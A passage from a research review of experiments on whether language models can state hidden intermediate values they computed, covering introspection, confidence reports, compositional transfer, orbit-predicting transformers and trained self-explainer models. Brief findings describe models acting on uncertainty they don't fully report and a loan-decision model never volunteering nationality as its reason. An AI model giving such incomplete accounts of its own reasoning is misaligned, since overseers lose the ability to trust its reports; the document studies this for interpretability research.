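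The second concern also affects earlier work. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) used a version of the Delegate Game designed to discourage models from relying on such cues. After a statistical correction for the remaining cues, most models' decisions to delegate tracked their uncertainty more closely than their stated confidence did. This suggests that a model can act on information about its uncertainty that it doesn't fully report.

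More detailed reports seem to be harder. *SelfReflect* found that current models could not summarise all the answers they considered possible and how likely each was, even when they reasoned first or were fine-tuned to do so. A confidence score compresses that information into one number, so success with confidence scores doesn't imply that a model can describe everything behind them.

### Does it matter whether the hidden quantity is constant?

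The split may arise because models can state a fact that stays the same throughout training but not a procedure with several steps. The fixed facts include a city, a function and a character's preferences, and training can build up a representation of each over thousands of examples. The difference between alpha and beta, however, changes with each example.

| Experiment | What the model had to state | Same throughout training? | Result |
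|---|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues, cities | The city behind a codename | Yes | Right 56% of the time |
| Treutlein and colleagues, unnamed functions | Which two functions it had learned | Yes | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Plunkett and colleagues | Weights for five attributes | Yes, for each character | Correlation of 0.50 to 0.54 |
| *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* | Confidence in an answer | No | Better after training on decisions |
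| *Do models say what they learn?* | Nationality as the reason for a decision | Yes | Never volunteered |
| Ryd, tables | The rule "subtract, then look up" | Yes | Generally not stated |
| Ryd, tables | The difference for one prompt | No | Not scored separately |

Whether the intermediate stays constant across training examples doesn't by itself explain these results. The rule in the table task is the same in every example, yet the models generally couldn't state it. The loan model's rule is also constant and has only one step, but nobody asked the model to report it. Confidence varies from question to question, yet training on decisions improved reports of it.

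The number of steps is a more promising explanation. In *Connecting the Dots*, models defined functions with a single operation more easily than functions that multiplied and added. The table task has more steps than any of those functions, since the model must look up two numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger and look up the result. It may also matter whether the model already has a suitable concept. A pretrained model has concepts for Paris, for adding 14 and for being unsure, and fine-tuning can connect a codename or a question to one of them. It also has concepts for the separate steps of the table task, but probably no single concept that combines them. This would fit the single directions that Wang and colleagues found in Gemma 3 12B after fine-tuning on cities and functions.

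If this explanation is right, a model's failure to state the rule doesn't predict that it will fail to state the number, because a model can easily name 12 even if it can't easily name "subtract, then look up." The models in the table task might have answered "12" to a direct question while describing the rules incorrectly. The confidence result makes this a little more plausible, because it also shows that a model can give a value without being able to describe the process that produced it.

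An experimenter could separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of constancy by training one model on several versions of the table task. In one version, the model would look up alpha and subtract a hidden number that is always 5. In another, it would subtract beta, which changes with every prompt. Both versions need one subtraction and a final lookup. If constancy helps, the model should state the hidden 5 more often than the varying result. Adding an operation to both versions would show whether longer procedures are harder to describe. The experimenter would need to score the rule and the value separately for each version and compare both scores with the untrained model's.

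### Small models, narrow training, or the wrong kind of learning

One commenter on Ryd's post objected that the two models were small and expected reasoning models to do better. Ryd pointed out that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, and the commenter withdrew part of the objection. Size could still matter. Treutlein and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on four tasks, and GPT-4 gave better reports on all of them, although on three it was no better at the task it had trained on. GPT-4 seems to have been better at stating what it had learned, not just at learning it.

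But small models can succeed too. The confidence study used a Llama model of the same generation and size as Ryd's, and Gemma 3 12B could name hidden cities and functions after Wang and colleagues trained a single layer. So size can't be the only difference between the successes and the failures. Running the table task on models of increasing size would measure how much size matters, provided that the experimenter also tested each model before training, since a larger model may simply be better at guessing the rule.

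Ryd considers narrow training a likely cause. The models were trained on ten phrasings of each prompt but only one way of using what they had learned, and they often failed at slight variations. The sorting models, for example, were notably worse at inserting a new number into an already sorted list. By contrast, Treutlein and colleagues trained on 19 functions at once with many variations in format, and Plunkett and colleagues used 100 kinds of decision. A model that needs the difference for only one purpose can store it in a form that doesn't suit other uses.

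We could test this by training the model to use the difference in more ways. It would answer some prompts with a colour, others with an animal from a different table, and others with whether the difference is greater than 10, with the total number of examples held fixed. If narrow training is the problem, answers about the difference should improve as the number of uses grows, even if accuracy on colours stays the same. An improvement would also support the idea that values are easier to report when many parts of the network can read them.

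Another commenter proposed that a model can learn the same behaviour either as a trait of the assistant character it plays or as a bare pattern in text. Plunkett and colleagues describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. The commenter's explanation is that many people in the training text take risks and say so. A model that learns to choose the risky lottery can therefore also learn that its character is such a person. Hardly anybody in the training text subtracts Greek letters to choose colours, so the model is more likely to learn that rule as a pattern separate from its character. If asked about the rule, the character then makes up an answer.

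The random preferences are some evidence against a strong version of this idea. No familiar type of person has the exact weights that Plunkett and colleagues gave Macbeth, yet the models reported them with moderate accuracy. Still, people describe themselves with traits like preferring low ceilings, and the models could have combined several of these. The loan study also fits the idea poorly, because an official who favours one nationality is a familiar type. Such an official would have good reason to keep quiet about it, though.

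A direct test would change only the framing and keep the model, the rule and the number of steps the same. One group of models would learn the colours as an unexplained mapping. The other would learn them as the choices of a named character who cares about the gap between two numbers, with different wording in each prompt and no mention of subtraction. If the second group were much better at reporting the intermediate, that would favour the commenter's explanation over model size or the number of steps. The untrained model would also have to be tested with both framings, since the character's interest in gaps is itself a hint.

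### Does it help to reason before answering?

The models in the table task had to answer with a colour without writing anything first, but a model could still reason before answering a question about the rule or the number. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) studies how much such reasoning helps with facts that follow from what a model learned in fine-tuning but that it never saw stated. For example, a model that learns that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded should be able to conclude that dogs are warm-blooded.

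They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on documents about invented categories with this kind of structure. They then taught it to search its memory in writing, first with a few worked examples from another model and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. This greatly improved its performance on conclusions that combine two or more facts. On some of them, it did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. It also improved on a second set of categories that appeared in the original documents but not in the reasoning training. Adding the missing conclusions to the fine-tuning data did not help with this second set.

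Reasoning helped much less when the model had to reverse a single fact. In one test, the model had learned to describe invented celebrities when given their names, and then had to name them from their descriptions. Without reasoning, it failed even with 16 attempts. With reasoning, it sometimes succeeded by listing names it remembered, recalling each person's description and checking whether it matched. This works only if the model lists the right name and remembers that person's description correctly. It still succeeded far less often than a model with the facts in its prompt.

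A model could find the rule in the table task the same way. It could propose "add", work out which colour that would give, notice that its own answer would be different, and try "subtract". *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* trained its model to do this kind of search. Ryd's models could write freely while learning Hot Square Capture, but their rewards depended on their moves, and they never found the correct rules. Letting a model reason doesn't seem to be enough unless it has also learned to use that reasoning to recall and check what it learned in training.

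Reasoning can also improve reports of a quantity that varies with the prompt. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) found that DeepSeek R1-32B, a reasoning model, was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then stated its confidence. Its confidence scores became much better when it was made to write a long chain of thought before answering. Podolak and Verma suggest that the reasoning lets the model explore the different answers it might give, much as an experimenter can by sampling many responses and checking how much they disagree.

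In both cases, the extra writing gives the model new material to base its answer on. This makes the answer more likely to be right but harder to interpret as a report, because a colour-trained model that is allowed to write before answering has even more opportunity to work out 12 from scratch.

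## After the target is learned, how much training does the intermediate still need?

Suppose a model trained on colours answers "17" when we ask for the difference, z, and the correct answer is "12". By the measure used so far, the colour training did not help the model report z. But the model may now need fewer examples to learn to report z than a model without that training. An experimenter can test this by training both models on examples that state the difference and counting how many each needs before it answers correctly.

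Write n(a) for the number of such examples after which a model states z with accuracy a on new prompts. Then

saving = n(a) without training on y ÷ n(a) with training on y

Needing 50 examples instead of 500, as in the invented figures from earlier, would be a tenfold saving. A saving of 1 would mean that training on y made no difference. Transfer can be zero even when the saving is large. For example, network B stored −24 instead of 12, but needed only one labelled pair to correct its report.

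The comparison is necessary because enough examples will teach almost any model to subtract. A model that states every difference correctly after 10,000 examples may have learned the whole calculation from them. The basic control is the same model without colour training, and a stricter control is the copy trained on shuffled colours. It would also help to teach the colour-trained model a quantity that the colours don't depend on, such as the sum of the two numbers, which takes the same two lookups as the difference. If colour training makes both equally quick to learn, the model has probably become better at reading tables in general, not at reporting the difference.

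The saving in examples of z can be large at an accuracy of 0.9 and small at 0.99, so a single figure can be misleading. That figure also leaves out the examples of y, which may be far more numerous. Training on y first to save examples of z is worthwhile only if y is much cheaper to label.

### Following a chain of words

The most direct measurements are from 2024 and come from small models without any pretraining. Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, trained models with the design of LLaMA and 150 million parameters from scratch. One of their tasks, PEN, requires the model to follow a chain of matching words without naming them. Here is a short input of that kind, made up for illustration:

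ab xy cd5gh mn2op ab4cd qr7st

The model starts at "ab" and outputs the word to its right, "xy". It then finds the word that begins with "ab", which is "ab4cd", and outputs the word to its right, "qr7st". Because "ab4cd" ends in "cd", the model next finds "cd5gh" and outputs the word to its right, "mn2op". No word begins with "gh", so the chain ends. The right answer is "xy qr7st mn2op". The matched words "ab4cd" and "cd5gh" determine the answer but never appear in it, so they are intermediate quantities. A related task, PEV, has the same input but requires the model to output the matched words as well as the words to their right.

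It would be hard to get PEN right without finding the matched words, because the inputs are designed so that the neighbours also form a chain, in a different order, and a model that follows the neighbours gives the wrong answer. But the model may represent only where a matched word is, as LLaMA did with the objects in boxes. It would then need to learn to copy the word from that position.

After a million PEN examples, a model had an accuracy of 0.98. Thomm and colleagues then fine-tuned it on different numbers of PEV examples:

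| PEV examples | PEV accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.48 |
| 8,000 | 0.92 |
| 12,000 | 0.93 |
| 25,000 | 0.97 |
| 50,000 | 0.99 |

They report no training curve for a model trained on PEV alone, so the closest comparison is with models that learned several tasks at once from random weights. One of these had 100,000 PEV examples, along with 100,000 of PEN and smaller numbers for simpler tasks. It failed PEN completely and reached 0.91 on PEV. The PEN-trained model did slightly better with 8,000 PEV examples, which suggests that PEN training reduced the number of PEV examples needed for that score about twelvefold. The true reduction could be smaller, because the multi-task model might have reached 0.91 with fewer than 100,000.

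The results don't allow a clean comparison at 0.99. The models that learned everything at once reached that level only when they had at least 500,000 PEN examples and had mostly learned PEN too. They had the same 100,000 PEV examples as the model that scored 0.91, so learning PEN may have helped them with PEV. But each figure comes from a single run, and more data may also have meant longer training. The researchers conclude that training on PEN made PEV easier to learn, but that the 25,000 to 50,000 examples needed for near-perfect accuracy are still a significant fraction of the number needed when training from scratch.

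The reduction in training also comes from more than having found the matched words. A model that starts from random weights has to learn what the letters are, how the input is laid out and how to find a match, all of which a million PEN examples teach. A control trained on a million examples of copying the same inputs would have learned the letters and the layout but not the matching, so comparing the PEN-trained model with it would better show how much having found the matched words helped.

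### An intermediate that the answer already contains

Thomm and colleagues ran a similar test with another pair of tasks. In PERM, the model follows the chain to its end and outputs the matched words in reverse order, each with a number. The number is the count of matches so far times the count of matches that jumped to the left. In PE, the simpler task, the model outputs the matched words in their original order, without numbers.

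A model with an accuracy of 0.98 on PERM reached 0.80 on PE after 1,000 examples, 0.96 after 3,000 and 0.99 after 20,000. Models trained from random weights on PE and other tasks scored 1.00 with 40,000 examples. As with PEV, nobody tested how few examples would be enough.

PE took fewer examples than PEV, but the model had already been outputting every matched word in its PERM answers throughout its training. It only had to learn to leave out the numbers and reverse the order. PE is also an easier task than PEV, so the smaller number of examples doesn't show that a model needs little training to report hidden intermediates.

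None of these models could have given a report they hadn't been taught to give. They had never seen ordinary language, and each task began with its own marker, so a marker for PEV would have meant nothing to a model trained only on PEN. The only way to measure transfer in such a model is to count how many examples it needs to learn the report. A pretrained model already understands the question "Which number did you look up?", so both it and its control may need far fewer than 8,000 examples.

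### Teaching the steps first helps much less

In the opposite direction, learning the intermediate operations first did little to reduce the training needed for the target task. Thomm and colleagues found that a model that can already copy, match and find neighbours does not quickly learn to combine these operations. The combined task, PEN, took about ten times as many examples as the simpler tasks together, and training on those tasks at the same time did not consistently help. With 500,000 PEN examples, accuracy was 0.93 with the simpler tasks and 0.74 without them, but with 750,000 it was 0.95 with them and 0.98 without. On multiplication, accuracy after 1.6 million examples was 0.77 either way, although the models given the simpler tasks had learned addition and single-digit multiplication almost perfectly. By contrast, a search program given matching and stepping left or right as ready-made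 operations found the PEN procedure from a single example.

Transfer is symmetric for one small training step but may be asymmetric over a full training run. A model that has learned PEN must have some way of finding matched words, which later training on PEV can build on. But a model that has learned only to copy and match still has to learn when to do each, because the simpler tasks don't reward doing them in the right order.

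Labels for the intermediate words helped much more when they were part of training on PEN itself. The researchers added two outputs to a 28-million-parameter model, one halfway through its layers and one three-quarters of the way through, and trained them to predict a neighbour word and the matched word to its left. This model reached 0.98 on PEN with 300,000 examples, while the 150-million-parameter model without the added outputs scored zero with the same number. Bai and colleagues found much the same with the running sum in multiplication. So a label for z seems more useful when it guides the computation of y than when the model is trained on z as a separate exercise. It doesn't always help, though, since Llama didn't learn to combine the invented facts about Russ and Hay when trained with a similar signal.

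### From several operations to one

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (September 2026) found the same asymmetry in pretrained language models. They used problems about data structures, which are ways of arranging items in a program. For example, the model might have to start with the array [1, 2, 3], insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1. Positions start at 0, so the array becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3] and finally [2, 5, 4, 3]. The last array is the target, and the two before it are intermediate quantities.

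The researchers call a problem compound if it has several dependent operations and atomic if it has only one. They trained one copy of each model on atomic problems and another on compound problems, for the same number of steps, and rewarded only a correct final answer. The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and five structures: arrays, binary search trees, Bloom filters, hash maps and heaps. The experiments with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used problems that mix insertions with deletions. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30.

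Atomic training improved the models on atomic problems but did little for compound ones, especially those that mixed operations. Compound training improved both, and roughly matched atomic training on atomic problems. The difference was largest on a task where the model builds a tree by combining results from separate branches. Every version of Qwen was near-perfect at the single steps, but on larger trees the version trained on single steps scored almost zero, and the version trained on whole trees did substantially better. A small test of function calling, where requests needed either one call or several, showed the same pattern.

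The models improved at the single steps after compound training, without any examples of those steps. This is transfer from y to something like z. But an atomic problem provides an array and an operation, so it specifies the whole calculation, as "What is 17 − 5?" does. The model can solve it without retrieving a value it computed on the way to another answer. The improvement therefore shows that the model became better at g, the operation that produces the intermediate, but not that it gained access to the result of an earlier calculation.

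The models may also have written out the intermediate arrays, because He and colleagues let them reason freely before answering. A model could write "[1, 2, 4, 3]" and continue from there. When the researchers required intermediate results in the answer, final accuracy fell, and they suspect the requirement restricted how the models reasoned, so they scored only final answers. How often the models wrote the intermediate arrays, and how often those were right, is unknown.

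Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, found something similar with functions that transform strings of text. Their models first learned from worked solutions that gave the result of each step, so they had practised writing the intermediates before reinforcement learning began. Training on chains of functions made the models as accurate on single functions as training on those functions directly. When the researchers left a function out of the reinforcement learning, they could repair the gap only by adding chains that contained it, not by adding examples of the function alone.

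### Why the steps come with the whole

He and colleagues give a mathematical reason why success on compound problems should carry over to single operations. Suppose that a mistake in the first operation always makes the final answer wrong. Then a model can't make first-step mistakes more often than it fails the whole problem:

first-step error ≤ compound error

A model that fails 4% of compound problems gets the first operation wrong in at most 4% of them.

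A test of single operations may contain a different mixture of cases. Let c be a case, meaning an operation together with the array or other structure it applies to. Let q(c) be how often that case occurs in the single-operation test, and q₁(c) how often it occurs as the first step of a compound problem. Then

single-operation error ≤ C₁ × compound error

C₁ = the largest value of q(c) / q₁(c)

If deletions from long arrays make up 30% of the test but only 10% of first steps, and no other case is more over-represented, C₁ is 3 and the guarantee weakens from 4% to 12%. The guarantee holds only if every case in the test also occurs as a first step, which is the coverage assumption. The argument also requires the model to treat a case the same way in the test as it does when the case is a first step.

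The assumption about mistakes matters most for hidden intermediates. Suppose a problem says to insert 4 at position 2 and then delete the item at position 2. A model that inserts 7 by mistake still returns the right array, so the right array is no evidence that the model inserted the right number. Similarly, if y is only the parity of the difference, a model can get the difference wrong and still get y right. The bound applies to the extent that getting y right requires getting z exactly right.

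However, the proof treats a solution as a series of steps, each with an output that is right or wrong, which fits a model that writes out its work. A network that goes from 17 and 5 to "green" in one forward pass may have no separate output for the subtraction. Even if its activations contain an accurate 12, the bound doesn't cover the step of putting that value into words.

In the opposite direction, from single steps to compound problems, mistakes accumulate. For a problem with T steps, He and colleagues bound the compound error by the single-step error multiplied by another coverage factor, which is normally at least T. With 20 steps, a 2% single-step error allows a compound error of up to 40% even with the best possible training coverage, compared with about 33% if mistakes were independent. The factor grows if solving a compound problem leads to cases that are rare in atomic training,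 such as a deletion from an array the model has just altered. This explains why knowing the steps isn't enough to solve the compound problem, but not why PEN took so many examples to learn.

### Planets without gravity

A model can also predict its target very well and still be poor at learning a quantity that physicists would use to compute it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters from scratch on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model received the positions of the planets and their star and predicted their next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

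Newton's theory explains these positions by the gravitational force between each planet and its star:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To compute where a planet goes next, a physicist could find the force, then the acceleration, then the new velocity and position. The force is an intermediate quantity on that route, and the model never had to output it.

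The researchers fine-tuned the model to output the force, giving it the true value at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

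These formulas show that no simple, correct law fitted the network's predictions, which is a striking failure for such an accurate predictor of orbits. But we shouldn't assume that the network applies the formulas themselves. A search for the best-fitting formula always returns one, and it will probably look absurd if the predictions contain large errors. The labels were sufficient in principle to recover Newton's law. A simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, and predicted the force from the two most similar labelled cases, recovered the law in all five samples.

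The model may have had no way to learn the planets' masses, since a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. For the orbits in our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses. In the larger experiment, they gave the model the force at two points in each test system, which would let it work out the missing factor. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. That model also failed, and the fitted formula made the force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

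The force experiment doesn't include a transformer trained on forces alone, so it can't show whether training on orbits first reduced the number of examples needed to learn forces. The method with access to the true masses and positions shows only how well a learner could do. The orbit-trained model never learned forces well, but it may still have learned them from fewer examples than a transformer trained on forces alone would have needed.

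A smaller test used three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt contained 450 positions from one orbit, with the size of the force at 10 of them. The models had to predict the other 440 values without being told that they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although these models could have stated Newton's law if asked. A model may therefore extrapolate badly from a few labels even when it has the relevant concept, so a poor result after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept.

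### Respecting and distinguishing states

For simpler settings, Vafa and colleagues measured how a model generalises from a few labels, and they did include untrained controls. One of these settings is Othello, a board game in which players place black and white pieces. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board position. A model trained on lists of moves has to predict the legal next moves, and the board position is the natural intermediate quantity between the moves already played and the legal next ones.

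The researchers gave every board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned the model on 100 labelled move lists. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and checked how the fine-tuned copies labelled other move lists. If a model represents the game by its boards, it should give two lists that lead to the same board the same label. The researchers call this respecting state:

R-IB = the chance that two inputs with the same state get the same output

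It should also be able to give different boards different labels, which they call distinguishing state:

D-IB = 1 − (the chance that two inputs with different states get the same output)

IB stands for inductive bias, a learner's tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both measures are needed because a model that always outputs 1 respects every state without distinguishing any of them.

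The other setting is a line with five positions. The model reads a series of moves (left, right or stay), and the state is the current position. The table compares a transformer with Mamba, another design for processing sequences, with and without earlier training on predicting moves.

| | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained on moves | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained on moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, line | 0.268 | 0.483 | 0.742 | 0.677 |
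| Mamba, line | 0.260 | 0.571 | 0.771 | 0.866 |
| Transformer, Othello | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba, Othello | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |

Training the transformer on Othello moves didn't make it treat identical boards more alike, and made it worse at telling different boards apart, even though its top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. On the line task, training made both models treat identical states more alike, though neither model's score came close to 1.

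Another result in the same paper points the other way. The researchers trained the Othello models on three facts about the board, such as which colour has more pieces. On that question, the transformer reached 95.6% accuracy if it had trained on moves first and 75.4% if it had not. On whether black has more pieces in the top or bottom half, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. These comparisons test whether training on moves reduces the training needed later, though they measure accuracy at a fixed number of examples rather than the number of examples needed to reach a fixed accuracy. Training on legal moves made facts about the board easier to learn, even though the model generalised poorly from 100 random labels.

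The errors suggest why both could be true. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and the models tended to treat such boards as alike. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned models to output the whole board, the models often produced boards that contained mistakes but still allowed the right set of moves. The models seem to have kept the information the target depends on and represented the rest less accurately. A model that keeps only part of the board can learn some facts about it quickly, but it has no stored information to use for the parts it has lost.

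### When predicting orbits does produce forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure with orbits came from how Vafa and colleagues chose to train the model. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins rather than as a number. Each bin was represented by its own list of numbers, which was random at the start of training. Until the model learned which bins were close together, two neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike to it than two distant ones.

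In their reply, Liu and colleagues examined the published model and found that it had learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of a coordinate from the bins' representations had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, and points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. They argue that a model needs accurate positions to compute distances, and distances to compute the force. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because they examined only the representations at the model's input. Later layers may recover more precise positions, since the model predicted the orbits almost perfectly.

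In small experiments with waves, they found that the shortfall 1 − R² followed a simple rule, where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the shortfall by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Using fewer bins reduces the shortfall but makes the predictions coarser. The model can instead be given the coordinates as continuous numbers, though Vafa and colleagues found that this worked less well than bins. Small errors build up when a model predicts each position from the last, so Liu and colleagues added random noise to the positions the model trained on. With noise, continuous coordinates did better than bins at every amount of data they tested.

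These changes produced a model that predicted orbits by fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton. The model used forces only when the researchers also limited it to the most recent positions.

The reason is visible in the equation for a small time step Δt. If r(t) is the planet's position and a its acceleration, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²

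Two positions give the first two terms, and the model has to supply the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. This is Newton's method. A model that sees a long stretch of the orbit can use Kepler's method instead, finding the ellipse and continuing along it without computing the acceleration. Both methods give the same next position, so the target doesn't favour either. Restricting the input ruled out Kepler's method, because the model no longer saw enough of the orbit to find the ellipse.

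This reply has two limits. Liu and colleagues introduce simplified orbits in which the central mass is always the same, so position alone determines acceleration. In the original data, the star's mass ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's, and a model would need at least one more position to estimate it. Finding a representation of the force inside the model also doesn't show that the model learns to output the force from a few labels, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested.

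### What makes an intermediate cheap to learn

The answer differs between experiments partly because the target depended more on some intermediates than on others, and because the model could write out only some of them.

| Training, then test | Intermediate | Could the model bypass it? | Did the model write it during training? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomm and colleagues, PEN then PEV | Matched words | Not easily | No | 0.92 after 8,000 examples |
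| Thomm and colleagues, PERM then PE | Matched words in order | Not easily | Yes, in reverse | 0.96 after 3,000 examples |
| He and colleagues, several operations then one | Result of an operation | Rarely | It could | Improved with no examples |
| Vafa and colleagues, Othello moves then facts about the board | The board | In part | No | Better than an untrained model |
| Vafa and colleagues, orbits then forces | Force | Yes, with an ellipse | No | Poor |

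One explanation for the pattern is that a model trained on y needs little further training to learn z if it can't get y right without z, and even less if it has already put z into words. If the model can get y right without z, further training on z has little to build on. The table can't confirm this explanation, because the experiments differ in almost everything else. For example, He et al. used models that had already been trained on general text and could perform many of the operations before the experiment, whereas the chain-following and orbit models started from random weights.

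A cleaner test could combine the two orbit studies. An experimenter would train one network on short stretches of orbit and another on long ones, then count how many force labels each needs to reach the same accuracy, with an untrained network as the control. The target, network size and labels would be the same, and only the opportunity to predict the target without computing the force would differ. If the network trained on short stretches needed far fewer labels, the likely reason would be that it had to compute the force to predict the target.

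The colour task most resembles PEN because the model can't easily find the right row without the difference, and it never writes the difference down. This suggests that colour training reduces the number of examples the model needs to learn to state the difference. There is less room for a reduction with a pretrained model, which can already subtract and follow instructions. Even without colour training, it might need only a few dozen examples, or none if told to "subtract the smaller number from the larger". The examples should therefore give only the tables, the two letters and the number, so that the control model, which has no colour training, has to work out the rule. A colour-trained model could then start ahead because it already has the rule, though it might still be subtracting afresh for each answer instead of reporting the 12 it used to find "green".

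## Does training on reports of some internal quantities carry over to others?

Training a model to state z requires examples where z is already known. These are easy to produce for 17 − 5, but nobody can label examples of what a model has inferred about a tampered camera. Trainers could instead train the model to report internal quantities they can check, and hope that its reports of the others improve too. Plunkett and colleagues found some carry-over of this kind when training on reports of one set of preferences improved reports of another.

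In the running example, the trainers might teach the model to report the two numbers it looked up, 17 and 5, and later ask for their difference, which it has never practised reporting. If it answers "12", it may just have subtracted 5 from 17 when asked.

Cases where the model makes a mistake are more informative. Suppose it gets the subtraction wrong, arrives at 15 and answers "blue". An accurate report would then be "15". If the model reports "12", it has given the correct result of the subtraction but misreported what it computed.

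Some researchers train a model to answer questions about itself. Others train a separate model to read its activations.

### Models that explain themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained "explainer" models to answer three kinds of question about a target model. The right answers came from experiments on the target or from automated labelling, so they didn't depend on the target's own account of itself.

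- What does a feature stand for? A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits a model's activations into many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The researchers inserted each feature into the explainer's input as if it were a word, and trained the explainer to output an automatically generated description.
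- What would a patch do? Given "Paris is the capital of" and an activation from "Rome is the capital of", the explainer predicts whether inserting the activation changes the target's answer, and to what. Running the patched target gives the right answer.
- Did a hint matter? Given a multiple-choice question with "Hint: B" attached, the explainer predicts whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and to what. Running the target without the hint gives the right answer.

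The researchers scored each feature description by having another model use it to predict how active the feature would be on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. They scored descriptions of whole activations, and of differences between two activations, the same way. The target model was Llama-3.1-8B.

| Source of the descriptions | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
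|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.451 | 0.497 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.446 | 0.493 | 0.324 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.406 | 0.211 | 0.123 |
| Label of the most similar training feature in the same layer | 0.294 | 0.407 | 0.286 |

The explainers trained only on single features, so the last two columns are the better test of carry-over. Llama-3.1-8B did much better than Qwen on both. But copying the label of the most similar training feature came fairly close to Llama's score, especially on differences, so resemblance to the training examples could explain much of Llama's success.

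Li and colleagues attribute the Llama model's advantage to privileged access, a model's ability to use information about itself that other models lack. But a different but closely related model, Llama-3-8B, did equally well as the explainer. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 0.126 on whole activations, then 0.338 after the researchers gave it a conversion, trained beforehand, from the smaller model's activations to its own. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from having activations in the same format. Like the readout for network B, an explainer whose activations have a different format has to learn a conversion first.

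A shared format also reduces the number of labels needed. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score for describing new features, while Qwen, whose final score was lower, reached only 35% of it.

An explainer that is given only a feature has no problem to solve, so it can't work out an answer itself and present that as a report. But a description such as "city names" gives the feature's general meaning, not the value the model computed on a particular prompt.

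The patching questions concern particular prompts. After training, Qwen predicted the full outcome of patches to itself in 64.0% of cases, and Llama predicted the outcome of patches to Qwen in 54.1%. For patches to Llama, Llama scored 48.6% and Qwen 41.7%. Before training, the models scored 5% or less on themselves.

But the inserted activation evidently added only a few percentage points to the explainers' scores. When trained without it, Qwen still scored 59.9% on itself and Llama 45.2%. The patch made no difference in about half of the cases, so an explainer could get those right by giving the target's usual answer.

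On the hint questions, Qwen scored 62.7% on itself and 33.1% on Llama, while Llama scored 18.2% on itself and 14.6% on Qwen. Each model explained itself better than it explained the other, but Qwen explained Llama better than Llama did. Training lowered Llama's overall score on itself from 21.0% to 18.2%, although it improved Llama's predictions of whether its answer would change. An explainer that tends to give the same answers as the target can also get a hint question right by ignoring the hint and answering the question directly, without access to any intermediate value.

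### When the model changes but its labels do not

Li and colleagues kept the target model fixed and trained a copy to explain it. "Llama explaining itself" therefore means a fine-tuned Llama describing the original Llama. They acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, because training on explanations may also change how the copy answers ordinary questions.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, made use of this problem. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if part of the prompt were removed, using labels based on its behaviour before training. The loss was

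L = L_explain + λD

where L_explain is large when the model gives the labelled explanation a low probability, D measures how far its ordinary answers have moved from the original model's, and λ sets how strongly training discourages such movement.

With λ = 1, some of the model's answers still changed, so some of its training labels were out of date. On new questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations fitted its new behaviour better 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. The researchers call this introspective coupling. With λ = 0, the model's behaviour changed more, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the new one.

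To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to predict, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the changed model's behaviour and explanations. This copy explained the changed model correctly in 78.5% of cases, compared with about 88% when the changed model explained itself.

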